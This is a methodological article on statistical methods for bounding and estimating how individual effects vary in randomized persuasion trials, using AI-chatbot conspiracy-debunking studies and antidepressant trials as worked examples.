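Tail subtraction gives one number per cutoff, while deconvolution tries to recover the whole distribution of individual effects. If the noise is unrelated to the effects, the distribution of changes in the treated group is the distribution of effects blurred by noise. The control group's changes show the distribution of the noise, so in principle one can remove the blur.

The calculation breaks each distribution into waves of different lengths, using what statisticians call its characteristic function $\varphi$. Blurring multiplies the waves, so to undo it one divides:

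$$\varphi_{\text{effects}}(t) = \frac{\varphi_{\text{treated}}(t)}{\varphi_{\text{control}}(t)}$$

Here $t$ is $2\pi$ divided by the wavelength. Long waves describe the broad shape of the distribution and short ones describe its details.

Noise almost erases the short waves. With a standard deviation of 15, it shrinks a wave 60 points long to 29% of its height, one 40 points long to 6%, and one 20 points long to about 1/66,000. Dividing each wave by its fraction restores the original height but enlarges the sampling error by the same factor. With 1,000 people in the treated group, the error in each wave is around 3% of the largest possible height. After division, the error grows to about 50% for the 40-point wave, and the result for the 20-point wave is meaningless. As a result, two samples from the same population can give completely different recovered distributions, with peaks that appear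 in one but not the other.

A second peak at 60, as in population B, might survive this because it is far from the main one. C's two groups are only 25 points apart, and no trial of ordinary size could separate them this way. Analysts usually stabilize the result by discarding the short waves, which flattens and widens sharp peaks, or by assuming a shape for the distribution. Someone who assumes that most people are unaffected and the rest share a single large effect can estimate the size of that effect and the share of people who have it, but the assumption doesn't come from the data. Rating scales also make the noise differ from person to person, because it can't push someone who starts at 90 up by 20 points.

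### The 2024 conspiracy trial and later tests

The historical model for a controlled comparison with an AI chatbot is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which reported two studies of Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described a theory in their own words and rated a one-sentence summary of it. The analysis included only people who rated it at 50 or above. The treated group then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory, while the control group talked with the same chatbot about firefighters, the medical system, or cats and dogs.

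Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group in Study 1, and by 12.3 points more in Study 2. In Study 1, 27.4% of treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The difference is 25 percentage points, so the conversation moved a net of about one believer in four below the midpoint. The study's entry rule made regression to the mean likely, but it can explain very little of this change, because the control group's belief fell by only about 1% of its starting level.

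These exact figures need some caution because *Science* has attached an editorial expression of concern to the paper. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers told the journal that they had applied the screening rules inconsistently between the manuscript and the published analysis, and problems with the public dataset had made some values hard to reproduce. The manuscript's abstract gives 2,190 participants, but the numbers given for its two studies, 774 and 1,553, add up to 2,327. The researchers say a reanalysis supports the original findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

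New data are more reassuring than a reanalysis. In the second of the 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the debunking conversation and by 1.4 after an unrelated one. More people dropped out of the debunking group, but counting every dropout as unchanged only reduced the effect from 13.2 points to 12.5. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports effects of about 7 points for theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, tested within days of each event. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) extends the finding to another kind of theory.

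Crossing the midpoint can take a very small change. A participant who started at exactly 50 had to fall by only one point, and more than half of these people in the treated groups did. The 2026 analysis therefore also reports the crossing rate for only those who started above 50. Of these, 23.1% ended below the midpoint, compared with 1.5% in the control group. Including the people at 50 raises the treated share only to 24.4%. But the crossing rate and the average together don't show how far individuals moved. If the people who crossed accounted for the whole 14.6-point average fall, they would have fallen by about 60 points on average. Many of them could equally have started near the middle, with most of the average fall coming from believers who became less sure without crossing.

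The first 2026 experiment tested whether the measurement procedure had produced the effect. In the original procedure, people explained their evidence before they rated a summary of their belief, and the summary often included that evidence. A lower second rating could therefore mean that they had rejected that evidence rather than the theory. Costello and colleagues left the participant's evidence out of the summary in one version and took the first rating before the explanation in another. Belief fell by 13.3 points in the first version and 10.3 in the second, compared with 10.9 in the original. The comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so they rule out measurement as the whole explanation but not as a modest contributor.

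In another version, participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and their belief fell by 9.1 points, which isn't clearly different from 10.9. If participants were mainly being polite, telling them the aim should have increased the effect, unless it also made them more resistant. Better evidence comes from a version in which the AI said that the theory was false but gave no facts or reasoned arguments. Participants could guess the desired answer just as easily, yet their belief fell by only 3.8 points, so politeness may explain a few points of the average drop but can hardly explain most of it.

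The participants' written explanations also give a rough count of how many people moved. The researchers asked people whose rating had fallen what they had found persuasive, and asked everyone else why they had not been persuaded. Excluding the version without facts, 584 explanations came from the first group and 474 from the second. So roughly 45% of the people who wrote one had not lowered their rating, even though the average fall was about 11.5 points. If the effect were 11.5 points for everyone, with normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 15, only about 22% would fail to fall, and less noise would make that share smaller. The top of the scale may hide some movement among people who were completely certain. Still, population A, where everyone moves by the same amount, fits these data badly. Many other patterns remain possible, and most of them don't include a strongly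 affected minority.

### Did the large changes last?

In 2024, the researchers contacted the Study 1 participants again after 10 days and after two months. Both times, the treated group's average belief was within one point of its level right after the conversation. An effect of 12.7 points remained when the researchers assumed that the 14% of participants who had not completed the follow-up had returned to their original beliefs. But 14% is close to the dropout rate at 10 days, and about 32% had dropped out by two months, at almost the same rate in both groups.

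Large changes could fade even if the average stayed stable. Suppose that of every 100 treated people, 20 fell by 60 points and 80 fell by 6, for an average fall of 16.8 points. If 10 of the 20 later returned to their old belief, the average would stay the same only if the other 80 fell by another 7.5 points each, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence. Without that coincidence, average belief would rise, and the 95% interval for the change over two months allows a rise of only about 2.3 points. No more than 4 of the 20 could therefore have returned completely. The stable average in this trial is fairly good indirect evidence that most large changes lasted, if there were any and if the people who dropped out were similar to the rest. When an average effect fades, as it did for the political attitudes in the comparison with human experts, it is much weaker evidence of who kept their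 change.

A more direct test would link each person's immediate change to their later belief. Costello and colleagues did this about a month after the Kirk trial, in a survey about a different attack, by predicting later beliefs from the first and second ratings together. They call the results only suggestive, because anything that affected people during the session and a month later, but not before the session, would create the same link. The method also estimates a single rate of persistence for changes of all sizes, so it can't show whether a 60-point change lasts as well as a 6-point one.

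Regression to the mean also makes belief change look less durable when a trial picks out the people with the largest changes and surveys them again two months later. In population C, the people who rise by at least 40 points rise by 46 on average, and 33 of those points are noise. If the noise comes equally from the two ratings, a later survey will find these people only about 29 points above their rating before the conversation, even if the chatbot's effect on each of them has not faded. A researcher would conclude that more than a third of the change had worn off. To avoid this, a trial could measure the belief twice after the conversation, preferably with different wording. It could then use the first of these ratings to select the people with large changes and the second as the starting point for measuring how much they later lose.

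## Comparing quantiles and spread between treated and control groups

Because participants are randomly assigned, the control group's final ratings show roughly how the treated group's ratings would have been distributed without the conversation. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups' medians, lowest tenths or spread, which can differ even when the means are close.

### Quantile treatment effects

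A quantile is the rating that a given share of a group falls at or below, so the median is the 50% quantile. If $Q_1(u)$ is the rating at quantile $u$ in the treated group and $Q_0(u)$ the rating at the same quantile in the control group, the quantile treatment effect is

$$\text{QTE}(u) = Q_1(u) - Q_0(u)$$

*Sharp Bounds in the Latent Index Selection Model* (2020) traces the idea to two statisticians, Lehmann and Doksum, who each published on it in 1974. Here is a trial with five people in each group, sorted from the lowest rating to the highest:

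| | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 50 |
| Treated group | 10 | 30 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 53 |
| Quantile treatment effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3 |

The quantile effects average 3, the same as the average treatment effect, which is always the case. It is tempting to conclude that the chatbot left sceptics alone and pushed supporters a little further. But the columns compare different people. Suppose that without the conversation the five treated people would have given exactly the control group's ratings. Their actual ratings could then match up in many ways, including these two:

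| Rating without the conversation | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating with it, if everyone keeps their rank | 10 | 30 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Individual effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Rating with it, if the strongest sceptic is won over | 75 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Individual effect | +65 | −20 | −20 | −20 | +10 |

Both versions produce the same trial data. In the second, the largest individual effect is on the person who would have given the lowest rating without treatment, even though the quantile effect at the lowest quantile is zero.

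The quantile effects can even be zero everywhere while individuals move a lot. Suppose half the participants would answer 30 without the conversation and 70 with it, and the other half would do the reverse. Everyone moves by 40 points, but the treated and control distributions are identical. In a less contrived example, ratings in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 30, and each person's ratings with and without the conversation have a correlation of 0.9. Every quantile effect is zero, yet about 46% of people move by at least 10 points, half of them in each direction.

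### Rank invariance and rank similarity

Reading quantile effects as individual effects requires assuming rank invariance, which *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022) describes as everyone having the same rank in the population under both treatments. For example, the person who would have the tenth-lowest rating if nobody talked with the chatbot would also have the tenth-lowest if everybody did.

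*On Quantile Treatment Effects, Rank Similarity, and Variation of Instrumental Variables* (2025) treats this as the strictest case of a weaker assumption, rank similarity. Rank similarity allows a person to move up or down the ranking by chance, but people with the same relevant characteristics must have the same distribution of ranks in both groups. *Instrumental Variable Quantile Regression* (2020) discusses how rank similarity can fail for savings plans with employer matching. A generous match can move people up the wealth ranking, but only if they join the plan. Trust in AI could cause the same failure in a persuasion trial. Of two equally sceptical people, the one who trusts AI more would rise in the ranking only after talking with a chatbot.

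A strongly affected minority violates rank invariance almost by definition, because a few people move past many others in the ranking. In population B, 5% of people move by 60 points. If control ratings are normal with a standard deviation of 30, and we ignore the ends of the scale, the quantile effect is about 1 point at the 10th percentile, 2 at the median and 6 at the 90th. Someone who assumed rank invariance would report mild persuasion of nearly everybody, slightly stronger among supporters, and would miss the people who reversed their opinion.

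At least the error has a known direction. As *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* notes, the average squared quantile effect can never exceed the average squared individual effect:

$$\int_0^1 \text{QTE}(u)^2\,du \;\le\; \text{mean}(\tau_i^2)$$

For the five-person trial, the left side is 25. Subtracting the squared average effect, 9, leaves 16, so the standard deviation of the individual effects must be at least 4. It is exactly 4 if everyone keeps their rank and 33 if the strongest sceptic is won over.

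### Effects on people who would have ended low or high

Some statements about who moved don't need rank invariance. In *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, Kaji and Cao (2025) rank people by the outcome they would have without treatment and consider the average effect within part of that ranking, such as the lowest 40%. Researchers can't identify these people in the treated group, but they make up 40% of it, so their average rating must lie between the average of the lowest 40% of treated ratings and the average of the highest 40%.

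For people ranked between $a$ and $b$, on a ranking $U$ that runs from 0 to 1, this gives

$$\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b \big[Q_1(u-a) - Q_0(u)\big]du \;\le\; \text{mean}(\tau_i \mid a<U_i<b) \;\le\; \frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b \big[Q_1(1+a-u) - Q_0(u)\big]du$$

In the five-person trial, the two people at the bottom of the ranking would average 20 without the conversation. With it, they average between 20 and 87.5, so their average effect is between 0 and 67.5. For the two people at the top, the average effect is between −60 and 7.5. The lower limit is therefore the useful one for people at the bottom, and the upper limit for people at the top. Kaji and Cao prove that no tighter limits follow from the data without further assumptions.

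When the range starts at the bottom of the distribution, the lower limit is the average of the quantile effects up to $b$. If the bottom half of the distribution is 5 points higher on average in the treated group, then the people who would have been most sceptical moved towards the chatbot's position by at least 5 points on average. This is only an average, and the lower and upper limits can be far apart. In population B, for example, the limits are 1.2 and 53 points, while the true average effect on the bottom half is 3 points.

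Kaji and Cao's main example is a trial of small loans in rural Ethiopia. Access to the loans raised the value of people's livestock by 226.50 Birr on average, with a 95% interval from −12 to 470, so the overall effect might have been zero. But for people who would otherwise have owned little or a medium amount, even the lower limit on the effect was clearly positive. This is probably because a few people own very large herds, whose value varies so much that it makes the overall average imprecise. Beliefs measured on a 0–100 scale have no such extremes, so a persuasion trial would probably gain less precision from this method, though the method could still show whether sceptics moved.

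### What unequal spread proves

Comparing spread takes only one number from each group, the standard deviation. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ be the standard deviations of the treated and control outcomes, and $r$ the correlation between the same person's outcomes with and without the conversation. The variance of a difference then gives

$$\text{Var}(\tau) = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2r\,\sigma_1\sigma_0$$

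Nobody can observe $r$, because each person has only one of the two outcomes, but it must lie between −1 and 1. Putting in those two values gives the limits:

$$(\sigma_1 - \sigma_0)^2 \;\le\; \text{Var}(\tau) \;\le\; (\sigma_1 + \sigma_0)^2$$

If the standard deviation is 33 in one group and 30 in the other, the standard deviation of the individual effects must be between 3 and 63. If it is 30 in both groups, the standard deviation of the effects can be anywhere from 0 to 60. Unequal spread therefore proves that the conversation affected people differently, but equal spread doesn't show whether it did. The spread would be equal if everyone moved by 3 points, and also if everyone swapped places in the distribution.

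One can say more by assuming that the effects are unrelated to the ratings people would otherwise give. The variance of the effects then simply adds to the control group's variance:

| Standard deviation | A: everyone +3 | B: 5% move +60 | C: 60% +13, 40% −12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual effects | 0 | 13.1 | 12.2 |
| Final ratings (control group: 30) | 30 | 32.7 | 32.4 |
| Before-and-after changes (control group: 15) | 15 | 19.9 | 19.4 |

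The spread of final ratings is only 9% larger in population B than in its control group, because people's initial views differed so much. Subtracting each person's initial rating removes those differences, and the spread of the resulting changes is 33% larger in B than in the control group. Researchers who recorded initial ratings should therefore compare the changes. Even then, B and C look almost the same. Researchers can use spread to detect that effects vary, but not to distinguish a few large conversions from moderate movement in both directions.

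With this approach, researchers don't need to guess in advance which kind of person is persuadable. Mills, Higgins and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects Using Analysis and Meta-analysis of Differences*, recommend it for medical trials for this reason. They also recommend pooling many trials, because their simulations found that a single trial will usually miss a difference in spread unless it is very large. Howes and Chapman (2024), in *Understanding variability*, add that a difference in spread changes how often extreme outcomes occur, which a comparison of means can hide.

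Mills and colleagues also list reasons for unequal spread that have little to do with who is susceptible. Some participants don't follow the treatment, some get a better therapist, and some treatments make a person's condition fluctuate more from day to day. A chatbot could similarly leave people unsure what they think. This would make their second ratings noisier and the treated group more spread out, even if no particular kind of person was easier to persuade.

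### How a rating scale changes the spread

The ends of the scale can narrow or widen the spread on their own. Suppose people are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a chatbot raises everyone's underlying opinion by 20 points. Everyone who started above 80 ends at exactly 100, so the standard deviation falls from 28.9 to 26.1.

Suppose instead that a claim is so unpopular that half the control group rates it 0, and some of those people would go lower if they could. Suppose also that the group's underlying opinions are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 20, and that every opinion below 0 is recorded as 0. Shifting everyone's opinion upward by 20 points moves many of them above 0, and the standard deviation of the recorded ratings rises from 11.7 to 17.3. In both examples, the recorded effects vary from person to person because of where people started and where the scale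 ends, so this variation doesn't show that some people are more easily persuaded than others.

Eligibility rules also affect the spread of ratings. The 2026 conspiracy experiments excluded people who started below the midpoint, so noise alone would have widened the second ratings somewhat, even in the control group. One treated group's second ratings had a standard deviation of 24.6, which should be compared with that of the control group's second ratings, not the treated group's first ratings. If the control group's standard deviation was 18, for example, the standard deviation of the individual effects would be at least 6.6 points.

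Mills and colleagues reanalysed a trial of online therapy for depression in which these explanations are hard to separate. After four months, depression scores had a standard deviation of 11.2 in the therapy group and 13.5 on the waiting list (P ≈ 0.06). Therapy had helped severely depressed patients most, which brings scores closer together, and adjusting for severity at the start removed more than half of the difference in variance. But the scale stops at zero and many treated patients scored near zero, which could also have reduced the spread.

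### The antidepressant dispute as a test of the method

The largest debate about comparing spread concerns antidepressants, and it raises a question much like the one about chatbots. On average, the drugs improve depression by about 2 points more than a placebo on a scale from 0 to 52, a difference doctors would hardly notice in one patient. Many believe this average hides a minority who benefit greatly.

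Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020), in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults*, pooled 222 trials with 61,144 patients and divided the standard deviation in the drug group by the one in the placebo group. The ratio was 0.98 for final scores and 1.00 for changes in score. Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020), in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, used 169 trials from the same collection and also got a ratio of 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.02.

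Another group analysed this collection using a different measure, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), and concluded that the effect does vary. Volkmann and colleagues reproduced the discrepancy, finding that the drug group's coefficient was only 0.82 times the placebo group's. But a constant benefit would produce about the same ratio. In their simulations, patients on placebo improve by 8.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.7. If the drug adds 2 points for everybody, the standard deviation stays at 7.7, the mean rises to 10.8, and the ratio of the two coefficients is 8.8/10.8, or 0.81.

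Dividing by the mean makes sense if spread grows in proportion to the mean. Volkmann and colleagues found that across the trials, when the average improvement was 10% larger, the standard deviation was only about 1% larger. Mills and colleagues object that the measure needs a scale with a true zero, such as cholesterol level, and depression scales don't have one. Attitude scales don't either, so persuasion researchers should avoid it too. Both points clearly favor the plain ratio on this part of the dispute.

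A ratio of 1 is much harder to interpret because its meaning depends on the correlation $\rho$ between a patient's improvement on placebo and the drug's additional effect on that patient. Volkmann and colleagues calculated how much the drug's effects could vary between patients if the true ratio were 1.02. If $\rho$ is zero, the standard deviation of the effects is at most 1.5 points, so nearly everyone gets close to the average benefit. At $\rho = -0.4$ it can be 6.5 points, and at $\rho = -1$ it can be 15.5. A negative $\rho$ means that patients who would do badly on placebo gain the most from the drug. They call this a strong assumption and think a near-constant effect is more likely. Munkholm and colleagues go further and suggest assuming that the average effect applies to the individual patient.

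The correlation doesn't have to be very strong, though. Suppose 15% of patients receive all of the benefit, about 13 points each, and the rest receive none. The ratio would be 1.18 if $\rho$ were zero, which the data exclude, but 1.02 if $\rho$ were $-0.28$, which is inside the interval. Volkmann and colleagues' own figures for an all-or-nothing response obscure this, because they appear to use the standard deviation where the formula needs the variance. For $\rho = -0.4$, they give 38% of patients gaining 5.2 points each, whereas the formula allows 9% gaining 23 points each.

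The quantile method left the same ambiguity in antidepressant trials. Meyerson, Pieper and Hoyle (2023), in *Use of Quantile Treatment Effects Analysis to Describe Antidepressant Response*, analysed 57,313 patients with severe depression from trials submitted to the US drug regulator. The median patient on a drug improved by 46.7% and the median patient on placebo by 33.3%, a quantile effect of 13.3 percentage points. The effect was positive at every quantile they examined, but shrank to 4.5 points near the bottom and 2.8 near the top. They conclude that if rank similarity holds, nearly all patients may get at least a small benefit. An earlier analysis of the same trials assumed that patients fall into a few distinct types of response, and estimated that about 15% benefit substantially. These two readings resemble populations A and B in the chatbot example.

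Meyerson and colleagues tested rank similarity by checking whether the drug's benefit depended on how depressed patients were at the start. It did when they measured improvement in points (P = 0.003) but not as a percentage (P > 0.99), so the result depends on the scale. The test would also miss the violation that matters most here. Population B would pass because its average effect is 3 points at every starting rating, even though 5% of its people move far up the ranking. Meyerson and colleagues had no data on other characteristics, and they accept that the truth may lie between the two estimates.

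For persuasion, a negative correlation is plausible, because people who would have agreed with the chatbot anyway have the least room to move towards it. Equal spread in a persuasion trial would therefore be weaker evidence of uniform effects than it is in the antidepressant trials. Unequal spread in the before-and-after changes, among people who started near the middle of the scale, would be much more informative.

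### A chatbot study that measured spread

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether talking with a chatbot changes how much people's values differ from one another. Their 200 American participants read three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. They wrote advice on each and then completed a questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. Nobody used AI for the third. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend anything, so this was not a persuasion trial.

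Right after the conversations, chatbot users favored personal goals over social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers did, on a six-point scale. By the third dilemma, this difference had almost disappeared. Rahman and colleagues also measured spread, as the distance between each person's profile of four broad values and the average profile of the others in the same condition. These distances did not differ clearly between chatbot users and readers right after the conversations. After the third dilemma, they were 8% to 22% smaller than at the start in the three chatbot groups and 11.5% larger among the readers. The contrast with the readers was statistically clear for ChatGPT and Gemini but not for Claude (P = 0.06).

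A profile has a direction, meaning which values a person puts first, and a length, meaning how sharply the person distinguishes between them. Rahman and colleagues separated the two for the 188 participants whose profiles had a direction on all three occasions. Relative to the readers, the spread in length shrank by 39% of its starting size, so people became more alike in how strongly they ranked their values. They did not come to share the same ranking, since the spread in direction hardly changed, apart from a slight increase right after the conversations.

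If the conversation had shifted everyone's profile by the same amount, the spread would not have changed. The result therefore suggests that the conversation was still affecting people differently at the third dilemma, when the average effect was about zero and a comparison of means would have missed this. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The comparison group had only 50 people, about half of the contrast came from an increase in spread among the readers, and it is unclear why the spread would narrow only after the shift in the mean had faded. The chatbot users had also spent several more minutes on the task. Some may have been tired by the third questionnaire and given similar answers to every item, which shortens a profile even if the person's values haven't changed.

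## Bounds on the share of people strongly affected

A randomized trial produces two distributions of ratings, one from people who had the persuasive conversation and one from people who did not. It doesn't show which rating in the first distribution pairs with which rating in the second. The results of the five-person trial in the previous section fit two different pairings, one with a largest individual effect of 10 points and one with a largest effect of 65.

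Researchers can bound the share of strongly affected people by considering every pairing that fits the data, rather than choosing one, and reporting the lowest and highest shares these pairings give. Statisticians call the bounds sharp if they cannot be narrowed without further information.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

Suppose 40% of the control group and 43% of the treated group support a policy. Everyone belongs to one of four types, depending on what they would answer with and without the conversation. If $w$ is the share the chatbot won over, the two percentages fix the other three shares:

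| | Would support the policy without the conversation (40%) | Would not support it without the conversation (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Would support it after the conversation (43%) | always support: 43% − $w$ | won over: $w$ |
| Would not support it after the conversation (57%) | put off: $w$ − 3% | never support: 60% − $w$ |

No share can be negative, so $w$ must be between 3% and 43%, and the share put off must be between 0% and 40%. At the lower limits, the chatbot persuaded 3 people in 100 and put off nobody. At the upper limits, it put off everyone who would have supported the policy without it, and persuaded all of the 43% of the treated group who support the policy. A larger trial with the same support rates would give the same ranges, even with a million participants.

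With $p_1$ for the share of supporters in the treated group and $p_0$ for the share in the control group, the general rule is

$$\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0) \;\le\; w \;\le\; \min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)$$

These limits are a case of the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, named after two mathematicians who published on the problem, Hoeffding in 1940 and Fréchet in 1951. The lower limit follows from the fact that two groups must overlap if their shares add up to more than 100%. Here, 60% of people would not support the policy without a conversation, and 43% would support it after one. These shares add up to 103%, so at least 3% of people must be in both groups.

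Economists often report the persuasion rate, which is the share of people won over among those who would otherwise have said no. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, recommend it because it leaves out people who already agreed. In the example, the persuasion rate is between 3/60, or 5%, and 43/60, or 72%.

Medical researchers care more about the share put off, since in a drug trial these are the patients who would have recovered without the drug but did not recover with it. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) calls this share the treatment harm rate, among other names, and describes several attempts to bound it, including one that used a second outcome to narrow the range.

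### Why rare outcomes give narrow bounds

The distance between the two limits equals the smallest of four shares: the shares of people who say yes and who say no in the control group, and the same shares in the treated group. In the policy example, the smallest is 40%. If almost nobody says yes without the conversation, the limits are close together, because the chatbot could have moved hardly anyone from yes to no.

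In the 2024 conspiracy trial, 27.4% of treated believers and 2.4% of the control group ended below the midpoint of the scale. So between 25.0% and 27.4% ended there because of the conversation, and the conversation kept at most 2.4% above the midpoint who would otherwise have ended below it. In the 2026 repetition, the shares were 23.1% and 1.5% among people who started above the midpoint, which gives a range of 21.6% to 23.1%. In both trials, the net share is almost the same as the actual share of people the chatbot moved across the midpoint.

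Researchers can use this when they design a trial by choosing an outcome that people almost never reach on their own, such as a rise of at least 40 points. In population B, where 5% of people move by 60 points and the rest do not, 4.9% of the treated group and 0.4% of the control group rise that far. The conversation therefore caused a rise of at least 40 points in between 4.5% and 4.9% of people.

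As with tail subtraction, this range doesn't show how much the conversation contributed to each rise. In population C the range is 1.8% to 2.2%, although nobody there has an individual effect above 13 points.

### Makarov bounds on large individual effects

Researchers need the full distributions of ratings to bound the share of people with an individual effect above 40 points. They can choose any rating $y$ as a dividing line. Someone whose rating is at most $y$ with the conversation and at least $y - 40$ without it has an effect of at most 40. Everyone with a larger effect must therefore have a rating above $y$ with the conversation or below $y - 40$ without it. Researchers get the first share from the treated group and the second from the control group. The sum of the two is an upper limit on the share of people with an effect above 40 points.

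Suppose ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 in both groups, and the mean is 50 in the control group and 53 in the treated group. With the dividing line at 71.5, 26.9% of the treated group are above the line and 26.9% of the control group are below 31.5, which is 40 points lower. At most 53.7% of people can therefore have an effect above 40 points. Any other line gives a higher limit. The lower limit is zero, because the data also fit a population in which everyone moved by exactly 3 points.

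Subtracting each person's initial rating from their ratings with and without the conversation lowers the upper limit considerably. The individual effect stays the same because the initial rating cancels out, but the changes vary much less than the ratings do. If the changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, with a mean of 3 with the conversation and 0 without it, the best dividing line is a change of 21.5 points. Then 10.9% of the treated group are above the line and 10.9% of the control group are below −18.5, so the upper limit drops to 21.7%.

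These limits are known as Makarov bounds. Kolmogorov posed the underlying problem, and Makarov and Rüschendorf solved it independently in 1982, according to *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (Zhang and Richardson, 2025). Heckman, Smith and Clements later connected these ideas to differences in how people respond to a treatment (*Path-specific harm decomposition*, 2026). Fan and Park introduced the bounds to research on treatment effects in 2010.

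Let $F_1(y)$ and $F_0(y)$ be the shares of the treated and control groups with a rating of $y$ or lower, and let $F_\Delta(c)$ be the share of people whose individual effect is $c$ or lower. Fan and Park's limits are

$$\max\Big\{0,\ \sup_y\big[F_1(y) - F_0(y-c)\big]\Big\} \;\le\; F_\Delta(c) \;\le\; 1 + \min\Big\{0,\ \inf_y\big[F_1(y) - F_0(y-c)\big]\Big\}$$

Sup and inf mean the highest and lowest values over all dividing lines. The share of people strongly affected, meaning those with an effect above $c$, is $1 - F_\Delta(c)$, so its upper limit is 1 minus the lower limit on $F_\Delta(c)$.

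The next table shows the formula's results for the before-and-after changes in populations A, B and C, with a noise standard deviation of 15 and no limits at the ends of the scale. The true shares are in brackets.

| Individual effect | A: everyone +3 | B: 5% move +60 | C: 60% +13, 40% −12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40 points | 0–22% (0%) | 0.1–23% (5%) | 0–28% (0%) |
| Above 20 points | 0–57% (0%) | 2–54% (5%) | 0–63% (0%) |
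| Below zero | 0–92% (0%) | 0–95% (0%) | 4–87% (40%) |

The upper limits are nearly useless for telling the populations apart, but the lower limits are more helpful. Only B has a lower limit above zero for effects over 20 points, so a very large trial could prove, without any assumption about the pairing, that some people moved that far. Only C has a lower limit above zero for movement away from the chatbot's position. Both of these lower limits are well below the true shares, though, and a small trial might not distinguish them from zero.

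Each range in the table also applies to only one cutoff at a time. The pairing that maximizes the share of people above 20 points is generally not the one that maximizes the share above 40, so a curve drawn through the upper limits is not a possible exceedance curve for any population.

### The correction for ratings that pile up

Fan and Park described their limits as sharp. Zhang and Richardson show that this is true of the upper limit on $F_\Delta(c)$ but not always of the lower one. If many people give exactly the same rating, the lower limit can be too low. The corrected version replaces $F_0(y-c)$, the share of the control group at or below $y-c$, with the share strictly below it:

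$$F_\Delta(c) \;\ge\; \max\Big\{0,\ \sup_y\big[F_1(y) - P(Y_0 < y-c)\big]\Big\}$$

One of their examples has three possible outcomes, 0, 1 and 2. Half of the control group score 2, and 70% of the treated group score 0. These shares add up to 120%, so treatment must have moved at least 20% of people from 2 to 0. The older formula gives a minimum of zero.

The correction matters for persuasion because people often choose round numbers or the ends of the scale, and it matters even more for yes-or-no answers. In the policy example, the older formula gives an upper limit of 100% on the share won over, while the corrected one gives the right answer, 43%. The true share is always between the older limits, but researchers who used them with clustered ratings may have reported a wider range than necessary.

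The ends of the scale can also narrow the range. The normal distributions in the 53.7% example put about 10% of people outside the scale, below 0 or above 100. Recording those people at 0 or 100 leaves the upper limit at 53.7%, because both groups average close to 50. But if the control group averaged 70, only 37% of people would rate below 60 without the conversation and so have room to rise by more than 40 points. The upper limit would then be 37%.

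### Narrowing the bounds with what is known about people

Researchers can also calculate the limits separately for different kinds of people and then average them. In the policy example, suppose half the participants were sceptics at the start, with support of 5% in the control group and 10% in the treated group. The other half were sympathizers, with support of 75% and 76%. The overall shares are still 40% and 43%.

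| | Control | Treated | Won over | Put off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 5% | 10% | 5–10% | 0–5% |
| Sympathizers | 75% | 76% | 1–25% | 0–24% |
| Average of the two | 40% | 43% | 3–17.5% | 0–14.5% |
| Everyone together | 40% | 43% | 3–43% | 0–40% |

Calculating the bounds separately for sceptics and sympathizers lowers the upper limit on the share won over from 43% to 17.5%, because a sceptic's answer with the conversation can no longer be paired with a sympathizer's answer without it.

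The lower limits can rise too. If support had gone from 5% to 15% among sceptics and from 75% to 71% among sympathizers, the overall shares would again be 40% and 43%. But the chatbot must have put off at least 4% of the sympathizers, or 2% of everyone, which the overall shares alone could not have shown. As *Path-specific harm decomposition* notes, Fan and Park showed that using such characteristics never widens the limits.

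For ratings, the most useful characteristic is again the initial rating. In the example with a standard deviation of 15, suppose initial ratings are spread evenly over the scale and people who would move past either end of the scale stay at that end. Calculating the upper limit separately for each initial rating then lowers it from 22% to about 14%. People who start at 90 hardly ever have room to rise by more than 40 points, and people who start at 10 hardly ever end above 40.

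With dozens of characteristics, there are too few people of each kind to do this directly, so researchers need a statistical model to predict the distributions. If the model is wrong, the limits may be wrong too. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (Ji, Lei and Spector, 2026) gives a method that avoids this problem in randomized trials. Applied to the Makarov bounds, the method amounts to using the model only to choose where to draw the dividing lines for different people. Researchers fit the model on one part of the data and calculate the limits from the actual outcomes in the rest. Any dividing line gives a correct limit, apart from sampling error, so a poor model only makes the range wider.

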